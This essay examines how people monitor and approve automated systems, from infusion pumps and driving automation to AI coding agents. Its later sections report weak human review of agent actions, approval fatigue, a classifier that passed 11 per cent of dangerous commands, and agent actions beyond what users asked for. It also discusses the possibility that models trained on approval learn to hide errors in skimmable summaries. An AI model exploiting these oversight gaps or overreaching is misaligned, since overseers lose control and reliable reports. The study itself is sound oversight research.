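High workload is a reason to automate more, but low vigilance is a reason to automate less. A controller handling heavy traffic near the end of a night shift may have both problems at once. A workload trigger would then automate some of the controller's tasks, while a vigilance trigger would return them to the controller.

Drivers found adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, less effortful than driving manually, according to research cited in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (Zhou and Liao, 2022). But the reduced effort may make them less vigilant and more easily distracted.

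Zhou and Liao argue for using performance instead of workload to trigger changes in automation. They cite a 2009 experiment by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser, in which a system helped participants recognise targets depending on how well they noticed changes. Participants had a lower workload and better situation awareness than when they had no help or constant help, so the two goals are compatible in at least one task. But a performance trigger does not remove the conflict, because it still has to distinguish overload from boredom.

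A system that measured both the amount of work and the operator's alertness could use different responses for different combinations.

| Amount of work | Operator alert | Operator not alert |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Automate routine parts of the work | Keep the automation on and call another person |
| Light | Leave the mode as it is | Return a task for a while |

The two air traffic control systems also suggest that the measures need not conflict if they apply to different stages of the task. Software could filter alarms for a busy controller, as in Toulouse, while leaving the controller to choose what each aircraft should do. The controller would spend less effort finding information but would still make the decisions that keep them involved.

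### Operator control or system control

One argument for letting operators choose the mode is that someone who answers for the result should be able to decide how the work gets done. Operators may also know things that the system does not measure, and a switch they make themselves will not surprise them.

One reason to let the system control switching is that people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate about their own performance and workload, according to evidence cited by Zhou and Liao. An overloaded operator may also be too busy to think about switching, and so do it too late.

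Montgomery's results support the point about surprise. In her first experiment, with 17 students, she counted how often they tried to reset a gauge while the computer was handling the task. These mode errors occurred in 1.4 per cent of display updates when students made every switch themselves, 6.1 per cent when the computer turned the automation on and students turned it off, and 9.4 per cent when the computer did both. In the later experiment, students had a lower rate of mode errors when they were prompted to make the switch in both directions than when the computer automated the task without asking. If a student ignored the prompt, the mode display changed colour step by step from white to red.

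The same experiments give less clear evidence on whether the students judged their own state well. Those who controlled the switching used the automation much less, and dealt with 86 per cent of the high gauge readings, compared with 95 per cent under the method that relied most on automation. The scoring gave them a reason to keep the gauges in manual control, so this was not necessarily overconfidence. When Montgomery adjusted the scores to give credit for gauges that the computer reset, the two methods scored almost equally, at 1,872 and 1,869 points.

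The robot experiments compared the forms of control more directly. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2023) followed up the 2019 work by studying the effects of practice. The table gives the average time to complete the search route in each experiment. The routes differed, so times are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Operator switches | Either switches | System switches | Joypad only |
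|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot, 16 people (2019) | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s | – |
| Real robot, 12 people (2019) | 327.9 s | 349.5 s | – | 366.3 s |
| Simulated robot, 20 people, fifth attempt (2023) | 280.1 s | 281.6 s | – | – |

Most participants in the 2019 experiments were students. In the first experiment, mixed-initiative control was 44 seconds faster than operator control, and participants rated it as less work. However, the same people had done the operator-control runs seven months earlier, so they had practice before using mixed-initiative control. The software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average mixed-initiative run, and none for four of the 16 people. It may have helped by letting participants concentrate on other tasks, but because it switched so rarely, practice could plausibly explain much of the gain.

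The comparison between mixed-initiative and system control is fairer, because participants tried both in the same experiment and in varied order. Letting the operator switch as well as the system saved 18 seconds, though participants found system control slightly less demanding. The system switched only about three times per run, which suggests many of the operators' switches were unnecessary. People who switched often under operator control also did so under mixed-initiative control, so some of their switches were probably due to personal habit.

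The advantage of mixed-initiative control disappeared with a real robot in a university building. Operator control was significantly faster than the joypad alone, but mixed-initiative control was not significantly different from either. Operators sometimes left the planned route, for example to read a hazard sign more closely. The software treated this as a lack of progress and took over, and the operator took control back. Mixed-initiative runs had about 15 switches each, compared with nine under operator control. The wait of a couple of seconds between the system's switches did not prevent these conflicts, because a detour could last longer.

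Runs with more system-initiated switches also took longer. The switches may have slowed the operators, or the software may have intervened more often for those who were already slow. With 12 participants, the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

In the 2023 study, ten people used operator control and another ten used mixed-initiative control, and each person repeated the task five times. Both groups improved by about ten seconds, and they did not differ significantly on the first or last attempt. After about 75 minutes, both were still slower than an experienced operator, who took 272 to 273 seconds. Chiou and colleagues concluded that practice had caused part of the mixed-initiative advantage in the earlier simulation. Groups of ten are too small to rule out a modest difference, but the study gives no reason to expect a large one in simple navigation.

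For ordinary switches, these results favour operator control with prompts, especially where the operator may have a good reason to depart from the plan. They do not cover cases where the operator cannot act, which is when system control should help most. Chiou and colleagues note that a robot with authority to switch could carry on or return to base if it lost contact with its operator.

Other systems may need a different response to be safe when nobody answers. If a pump prompts a nurse to take over and gets no reply, switching to low automation would leave the patient waiting for a decision. The hospital should decide in advance what the pump does then. For example, it could hold the last approved dose within fixed limits while it calls someone else.

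## Monitoring a system that acts by itself

When a system chooses and carries out actions by itself, the operator's job is to notice when it goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this job in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control. Designers automate the parts of a task that they know how to automate, and the operator keeps the rest. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) quotes a passage in which Bainbridge divides the operator's remaining work into monitoring the system and taking over from it.

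Better automation makes it harder for the operator to watch the system and to step in. The system needs help less often, so the operator has less reason to watch and less practice at stepping in. The cases that still need a person are those the designers could not handle. For example, a nurse may watch a pump set correct doses for months, and the first wrong dose will probably be for an unusual patient.

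Before the nurse can correct that dose, she has to notice it. She could fail to do so for at least four reasons.

| Cause | What happens at the bedside |
|---|---|
| Falling vigilance | The longer the nurse watches, the worse she becomes at detecting a rare error |
| Attention moved to other tasks | She is looking after another patient |
| Mind wandering | She is facing the screen but thinking about something else |
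| Loss of understanding | She reads the dose but no longer knows why the pump chose it |

### Vigilance and competing tasks

Vigilance is the ability to stay alert and keep paying attention. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews decades of research in which people became worse over time at detecting rare, unpredictable signals. It also cites a study of aviation incident reports, which found a probable failure of vigilance in 77 per cent of the incidents where over-reliance on automation was a suspected factor. An airline cannot use this figure to estimate how often its pilots lose vigilance, because the reports cover only flights on which something went wrong.

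Competing tasks can produce the same failure much sooner. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of this. In two experiments, 40 people worked on a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a moving marker on target and managed the fuel by hand, while automation monitored the system for malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the automation missed.

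The researchers defined reliability as the percentage of malfunctions that the automation detected. It stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability detected substantially fewer automation failures than those with alternating reliability. According to Gouraud and colleagues, participants detected more than 70 per cent of malfunctions when they monitored by hand, and considerably fewer when automation did the monitoring while they worked on the other tasks.

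When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This pattern is easier to explain by how people divided their attention than by boredom alone, since watching a system with nothing else to do is duller than doing three tasks at once. People with several tasks seem to have attended to the ones that would suffer otherwise and left the automated one alone. Gouraud and colleagues note that eye-tracking studies support this explanation, since operators look at the underlying readings less often when automation is handling them.

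The sessions lasted only half an hour, so the single-task result is not evidence that a nurse watching one pump would stay alert all night. The participants were not pilots, and the automation failed often enough for the researchers to measure detection within a session, whereas some operators of real equipment may never see a failure.

### Mind wandering and loss of understanding

An operator's mind can wander even when no other task competes for attention. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew approaches to landing in a simulator and reported at intervals what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds wandered more when there was more automation and when they didn't need to interact with it. They tended to spend the free time thinking about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight.

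When operators trust a reliable system, they may have attention to spare, and their minds may then wander. Gouraud and colleagues consider this likely, but they acknowledge that mind wandering might come first and make operators more complacent. The same three researchers reported in 2018 that mind wandering affected how engaged people were with the task but did not depend on how reliable the automation was. If that result holds, making a system less reliable would not stop an operator's mind from wandering.

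Operators can lose understanding even when they are paying attention. In one study that Gouraud and colleagues cite, air traffic controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft. In another, controllers who only watched were slower to answer questions about the traffic and remembered less of it as it became busier.

A poor display can cause the same trouble. Gouraud and colleagues give the example of an airliner that crashed near Mont Sainte-Odile in France after the pilots selected the wrong unit for the descent, which made it far steeper than they expected. The unit was shown on the selection button but not on the display, so a pilot could read the number and still misjudge how steeply the aircraft would descend.

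### Signs of disengagement in the eyes

These causes are hard to separate because an operator on a long, quiet shift is both tired and under-occupied. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to tell them apart. Twelve volunteers aged 24 to 31 watched a simplified aircraft display showing altitude, speed, heading and flap position. When the autopilot made a large change to one of these, they had to judge whether the change was correct, meaning that it went in the same direction as the previous large change.

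The wait between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds, and the session lasted about 90 minutes. The researchers intended longer waits to make participants disengage from the task, and time spent in the session to lower their vigilance. They measured eye movements during the four seconds before each change, when nothing on the screen needed a response.

| Measure | After a longer wait | Later in the session |
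|---|---|---|
| Rapid eye movements | Fewer | No clear change |
| Fixations (periods when the eyes rest on one point) | Fewer and longer | Same number, but shorter |
| Blinks | Slightly fewer | More frequent and longer |
| Eyelid opening | No clear change | Narrower, though this varied between people |
| Response time | Slower | No clear change |

The opposite changes in fixation length are the best evidence that disengagement and tiredness are different states. The practical effect was small. Participants responded about a quarter of a second more slowly after the longest waits than after the shortest, and accuracy stayed at about 90 per cent.

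That accuracy figure leaves out the roughly 10 per cent of trials in which participants gave no response. Missing a change altogether is the most serious failure for an operator, so the results may understate the harm. The participants also never waited much more than a minute and a half, whereas the operator of a reliable system may wait for months.

### Partly automated driving

Far more drivers than pilots supervise automation. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combines 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared manual driving with SAE Level 2, where the driver only monitors. The table gives their results as standardised differences, which divide the change in the average by a measure of how much the results vary. A difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

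| Measure | Size of difference | Result with automation on |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.04 | No significant difference |
| Looking away from the road and other driving-related areas | 0.51 | More |
| Side tasks such as using a phone, in simulators | 0.76 | More |
| The same side tasks, on real roads | 0.11 | No significant difference |

The original studies disagree. One found that automation reduced drivers' workload, another found no effect, and a third, with only eight drivers, found an increase. One study of where drivers looked found longer glances at the touchscreen with automation on, but no increase in the average total time spent looking away from the road. Some of the disagreement may come from measurement, because drivers' own ratings, their heart rates and their reaction times to a separate signal do not always agree. A slow reaction can also mean either that a driver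 is overloaded or that they have stopped paying attention.

The evidence that drivers look away more is the strongest. It comes from 17 groups of drivers, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had left out studies with null results. They did find such signs for workload and side tasks. The simulator result for side tasks rests on only three groups. Nobody can be hurt in a simulator, so drivers may take risks there that they would avoid on a road. But an experimenter rode along in most of the road studies, which may have made drivers more careful.

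Vasta and Biondi suggest that automation leaves drivers with too little to do, so they look for something else to do. This seems to conflict with the finding that workload hardly changed, unless drivers take on other tasks so quickly that their total workload stays about the same. The studies were not designed to test that. Experience may also matter, since in one of the road studies, drivers who already knew Level 2 systems did more side tasks with the automation on, even though drivers as a whole did not.

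### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat behind the wheel to watch the car and intervene if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

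The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber had arranged for the manufacturer's collision warning and emergency braking to be off whenever its own system was driving. The operator had been looking at her phone and looked up too late. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

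The Board named the operator's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause and called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency. It also held Uber responsible for conditions that made such a failure more likely. The company rarely reviewed the recordings of its operators, and it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

The crash shows that a professional whose only job is to supervise a car on a public road can stop watching, even when the system is still being tested and a missed failure could kill someone. One crash cannot establish how often this happens. A second person might have noticed both the phone and the pedestrian.

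### When a more reliable system lets more failures through

Improving a system can make the combined performance of the system and its operators worse if the operators then watch it less closely. In an invented example, a hospital's dosing software makes 10 serious errors in 100,000 cases, and the nurses miss 20 per cent of them, so 2 reach patients. Retraining reduces the errors to 5. The nurses now see so few that they check less often and miss 60 per cent, so 3 reach patients.

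uncaught failures = failures × share that the operator misses

In the earlier example of a retrained model, more errors got through because they had moved to cases the doctors did not check. Here the errors could be of the same kind as before, and the nurses' behaviour explains the difference.

| Errors per 100,000 cases | Share missed | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (old version) | 20% | 2 |
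| 5 | 60% | 3 |
| 5 | 40% | 2 |
| 3 | 60% | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 100% | 1.5 |

The new version is safer as long as the share of errors the nurses miss grows by a smaller factor than the number of errors shrinks. If errors halve, the nurses can miss up to twice the share they missed before. If they miss 60 per cent, the software has to make fewer than about 3.3 errors per 100,000 cases. If it makes fewer than 2, it is safer than the old arrangement even if nobody watches it, provided that the errors are no more harmful than before.

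Laboratory results support the direction of this effect but don't establish its size. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, cite an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people who did the task by hand. Nobody can infer from such experiments how many errors nurses would miss at a rate of 5 per 100,000 cases.

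The hospital could not easily find out from its own records either. A unit that treats 50 patients a day would take about five and a half years to reach 100,000 cases, and would then have about five errors to study. The hospital should therefore be wary of treating an improvement in the software as a reason to raise the pump's level, unless the software would be safe enough with no one watching.

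### Fault or sensible use of attention

The word "complacency" suggests that the operator is to blame, and researchers disagree about whether that is fair. An operator with several tasks has to neglect something. Merritt and colleagues note that it may be rational to neglect the automated task, particularly when the automation is very reliable.

Suppose a nurse needs one minute to check a dose, and a check always reveals an error. With 10 errors in 100,000 cases, finding one takes an average of 10,000 minutes. If an update reduces the errors to 5, it takes 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours. That much checking may be worthwhile if the error would kill the patient, but not if it would delay recovery by an hour. A nurse who checks less after the update may have sensibly decided that her time does more good elsewhere.

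An operator who checks a system at the right rate will still miss some failures, so a missed failure is poor evidence of complacency. Some researchers have inferred complacency from the miss itself, which Merritt and colleagues call somewhat circular, because complacency is then both the name for the error and its explanation. The alternative is to compare how often operators check with how often they should, given the failure rate and the stakes.

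That standard is fairer but hard to apply. The nurse cannot know how often to check unless someone tells her how often the current version fails and how much harm its failures do, and retraining may change both. If the hospital has given her six other patients, most of the responsibility for the missed error lies with how it arranged the work. The Tempe operator has a much weaker defence, because a missed failure could kill someone and she was using her phone.

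Some people may be more inclined to complacency than others. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 online workers about their attitudes to monitoring automation, and then how often they would check it in imagined situations. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.42 in magnitude. Nobody in the survey monitored a real system, so the result is weak grounds for using such a questionnaire to choose operators. Studies have found complacency in experts as well as novices, so experience does not eliminate it.

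### AI agents

Software agents are particularly difficult for their users to monitor. In their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out that the person overseeing an agent is usually also trying to get something done with it. The user therefore has competing tasks, as in the 1993 experiments, but also has much more to watch, because an agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its tool use faster than a person can read them.

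Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of such systems also weakens the judgement and skills that oversight requires. They add a risk that older automation did not have. Developers often train models on users' reactions, so if tired users approve work they have not examined, the approval may count as success. The next version could then learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make its errors still harder to notice.

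They present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it. They base their argument on earlier research and users' accounts of their own experience, and ran no new experiment on people overseeing agents. Some of that research is not closely related to monitoring, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

They consider the objection that people will learn to supervise agents, just as people learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that depend on earlier ones. This is a good reason to expect learning to be harder, but it does not rule out improvement with practice. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, they write that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood.

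### Remedies and their evidence

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to find out whether the overseer catches them. A missed error could lead to a break, a change of duty or more training for the overseer. They have not tested this, but the hospital could use it to estimate the share of errors its nurses miss. If nurses missed 60 of 100 planted errors, the true share would probably lie between 50 and 70 per cent. The planted dose would have to appear on the screen without the pump delivering it.

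Planting errors may also improve monitoring, because people detect a larger share of signals when signals are more common. But this would distort the estimate of how well the nurses monitor without planted errors. If the hospital plants 100 errors among 100,000 cases, the nurses face 105 errors instead of 5 and will probably watch more closely. The hospital should therefore keep planting errors for as long as it relies on the estimate.

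Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation and breaks to counter falling vigilance. In the 1993 experiments, the difference between constant and variable reliability appeared after about 20 minutes, but the single-task result suggests that the participants had shifted their attention and were not simply tired. Very short turns may therefore not solve the problem. A fresh nurse with the same competing tasks and the same trust in the pump could neglect it just as quickly, and she would also need time to learn what had happened before she arrived.

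A clearer display helps people understand a system more than it helps them pay attention to it. Merritt and colleagues cite two attempts to prevent complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen, and both failed. They also cite evidence that complacency is more likely when a system doesn't explain its behaviour. A pump should therefore show the dose with its unit, the reason for the latest change and what it will do next, but the hospital should not expect a larger or more central screen to keep the nurse watching.

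An alarm can alert a nurse who is not looking at the pump. But false alarms commonly lead people to ignore a system or stop using it, as Parasuraman and Riley wrote in *Humans and Automation* (1997). They blame designers who do not consider how rare the problem the alarm is meant to detect is. Suppose an alarm sounds for 90 per cent of wrong doses and 1 per cent of correct ones. If 5 doses in 100,000 are wrong, it will sound correctly 4 or 5 times and falsely about 1,000 times. For half of its alarms to be genuine, it could sound for only about 1 in 22,000 correct doses.

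An alarm also has to detect errors that the main system misses, so it should not depend on the same sensor or model. The monitor that OpenAI added to its long-running model is a recent example, but the evidence for it is limited and comes from replayed incidents. Alarms that monitor the operator are further from use. In Ficarella and colleagues' study, software used eye movements to predict whether the next response would be fast or slow, and it was right at most 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

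Briefly returning the task to manual control has more direct experimental support as a way to keep an operator involved than planted errors or rotation. None of the three makes it safe to rely on one person to catch a failure that comes once in several years. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which people examine a system's results over days or weeks. For errors that do slow, reversible harm, the hospital can rely on systemic oversight through random audits. If an error could kill a patient within minutes, an audit would come too late. The pump then needs a hard limit on its doses or a doctor's approval before it acts, unless it fails so rarely that the hospital would accept the risk with nobody watching.

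## Reviewing and approving a system's proposals

In the low-automation mode, a system proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. A doctor who reviews dose recommendations this way sees every one before it takes effect, whereas a nurse who supervises a self-acting pump gets no signal to check it. But the doctor may have to review a hundred recommendations a day, and it is hard to judge each one properly when nearly all of them are right.

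### The steps of one review

Suppose the software recommends a dose for a patient recovering from surgery. A full review has four steps:

1. The doctor reads the proposal, including the drug, the unit and the patient's name.
2. She gathers evidence that does not come from the software, such as kidney tests and a list of the patient's other drugs.
3. She judges whether the dose fits that evidence.
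4. She approves the dose, changes it or refuses it.

The software's explanation is no substitute for independent evidence. If the software has used the wrong body weight, its explanation will justify a dose based on that weight. The doctor could instead work out a rough dose before she looks at the recommendation. This makes her less likely to be swayed by it, but takes some of the time the software was meant to save.

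A refusal can also achieve less than the reviewer intends. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit AI agents, describes an interviewee who refused several requests. The agent then tried a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit set by those refusals. Reviewers therefore need a way to rule out a result, such as the deletion of a folder, as well as a single command.

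### Where reviewers miss a defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, traced how far people get through these steps. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail and a comment that exposed the problem. In the remaining two, it had a defect that the checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

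Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result. The table shows how many tasks reached each stage on the usual route to a fix. Participants fixed two more defects by other routes.

| Stage | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
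| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Few participants skipped the review altogether. The largest loss came from 23 tasks in which they made only general checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the total should be zero, whereas testing it with a cancelled charge would not have.

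Participants could not tell when they had missed something. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which the defect remained. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though they presumably spent some of the extra time fixing what they had found.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

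The overall success rate of 39 per cent is a poor predictor of success in other work, because rates ranged from 8 to 75 per cent between tasks and defects were far more common than they would be in a system that an organisation had approved for use.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is relying on a system's advice, or the lack of it, instead of checking the evidence oneself. It differs from complacency because a reviewer can look at every proposal and still give the system's answer too much weight.

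Relying too much on a system leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a doctor approves a dose that is too high for the patient's kidneys even though the test results are on her screen. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. For example, if the software usually warns of drug interactions, a doctor who sees no warning may assume there are none.

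Participants accepted code with silent defects, some of them because the checks had found no problems. One said that when the checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct".

Approval procedures mainly protect against errors of commission. If the software fails to recommend a drug that a patient needs, the doctor has no proposal to review. The hospital would have to find such cases by reviewing a sample of patients for whom the software proposed nothing.

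### High workload

If a proper check takes three minutes and 30 recommendations arrive each hour, the doctor has 90 minutes of checking to do every hour. The work stops until she answers, so she is under pressure to check less carefully rather than let patients wait or find a colleague to help.

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) argues that systems which choose cases for review wrongly assume that the reviewer always has the same capacity. Its example is a sailor who monitors a submarine's computer network. The sailor is busiest when the submarine is in shallow, crowded waters, which is also when an intrusion would do the most damage. An overloaded reviewer may ignore the display or approve whatever is on it. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could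 not deal with 67 per cent of them.

Conklin and colleagues propose estimating a sailor's workload from the submarine's own instruments and showing fewer low-value alerts when the workload is high. They have not yet tested whether this estimate predicts how well people review.

### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

People can also stop reviewing proposals because approval has become a habit, or because they decide reviewing is not worth the trouble. The best large-scale data come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on full automatic approval.

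Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
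| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic argues that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. Newer users approve actions beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. In the terms used here, many experienced users have moved the agent from the low-automation to the high-automation mode.

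The data do not show whether users stopped the right actions. If 100 of 10,000 turns contained a harmful action, a user who interrupted 900 turns might have stopped all 100 or none. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had enough help to continue alone.

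Anthropic also acknowledges other explanations for the trend. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more intervention, and the default settings steer newcomers towards approving each action. People who dislike the agent may stop using it, so the experienced users who remain would be the more trusting ones. Claude itself classified the reasons. Software is unusually easy to test, so doctors who stopped approving each dose might have no comparable way to notice mistakes.

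Practice with agents may not make people better at finding errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their Python skills more highly fixed more silent defects, but those with more experience of AI agents did not. The experiment had 36 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit from experience.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

A later experiment measured whether people stop the actions they should. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. That figure does not prove that they approve by habit, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to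 a clearly dangerous command, which could not run.

Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, a classifier that blocks destructive or irreversible actions. The table combines its figures.

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89 per cent. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the automated check alone. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue, the tendency to examine requests less carefully as they accumulate, could explain this drop. However, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

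The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic, which sells the product, ran the comparison and did not report how many harmless commands the automated check blocked in the experiment. The gap is still too wide for these problems to explain easily.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. It still advises users to review for themselves any high-stakes changes the agent makes to systems in live use. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that automated checking was better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

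### When review makes the result worse

Even an attentive reviewer can do harm by changing proposals that were right. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *d* the share of right proposals that the reviewer makes wrong. Then

error rate after review = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *d*

Suppose the software gets 40 of 1,000 doses wrong, while doctors working alone would get 100 wrong. When doctors review the software's doses, they correct half of its 40 errors but make 3 per cent of the 960 correct doses wrong. About 49 doses are then wrong, which is roughly half as many as when the doctors work alone but more than when the software's doses are used without review.

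Review reduces errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *d*. In the example, doctors would have to spoil fewer than about 2.1 per cent of the correct doses. If retraining cut the software's error rate to 1 per cent and doctors still corrected half of the errors, the limit would fall to about 0.5 per cent. A review that reduced errors with the old version could therefore increase them with the new one. The hospital also has to consider how serious the errors are, because catching one fatal dose may justify making several other doses slightly worse.

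Experiments on combinations of people and AI show the same pattern on average. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with AI that did not generate text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. The table gives standardised differences, like those for partly automated driving.

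| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI together, against the person alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Person and AI together, against whichever did better alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

The two sets of studies hardly overlap, which makes the agreement more convincing. But only 171 of the newer results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and those experiments may not be typical. AI agents searched for studies and extracted data for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

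The averages cover many ways of working together, and approving proposals is only one of them. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so a hospital could not use the averages to predict what its own doctors would add. The averages do show that the hospital needs to know how the software would do alone, as well as how doctors do with and without it.

In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI tended to do better when each handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain the association. If dividing the work did cause the improvement, that is a reason to give doctors the cases they handle better than the AI, rather than ask them to check everything.

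### Testing whether approval is real

An organisation can examine reviewers' decisions to judge whether they are paying attention, since their confidence is not a reliable sign. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest several measures for banks that use AI agents.

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approve | Too short to have opened the evidence | The reviewer already knew the case |
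| Share of proposals edited | Close to zero | The proposals are good |
| Share of proposals rejected | Close to zero | The proposals are good |
| Share of planted errors caught | Low | The planted errors are harder to spot than real ones |

A healthy rejection rate can also mislead. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and that two doctors each reject 30, a rate of 3 per cent. One rejects 27 wrong proposals and 3 right ones. The other rejects proposals at random, and so catches about one of the wrong ones.

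The hospital can tell these doctors apart by planting errors in the software's proposals, just as it can test nurses who monitor the pump, as long as it blocks any wrong dose that a doctor approves. The errors should resemble the software's real ones, and some should come late in a shift, since Anthropic's testers did worse after many requests. To find out how often doctors wrongly change or refuse correct proposals, the hospital could ask another doctor to judge a sample of the changes and refusals.

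A hospital needs to plant many errors before it can judge how well one doctor catches them. If a doctor catches 8 out of 10, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. Results from a whole department would be more reliable, and also fairer if doctors miss errors because they have too much work.

Hsu and colleagues would let the results change a system's official classification. If the records show that people approve by reflex, the bank should classify the agent as one that handles the whole task and relies on a person only as a fallback, even if its settings require approval for every material action. Their proposal is a working draft without test results, but it fits the earlier point that doctors who approve by habit have already raised the software's level of autonomy.

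### Approving every action or only some

The obvious way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask people to approve only the actions that matter. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents running on its models and estimated that 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At 15 seconds each, reviewing 1,000 actions would take more than four hours, while spending five minutes on each of the 8 irreversible ones would take 40 minutes. Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, arguing that they would slow work without necessarily making it safer.

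Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a version of selective approval. In the study, 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and a model reviewed the actions for a second group. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

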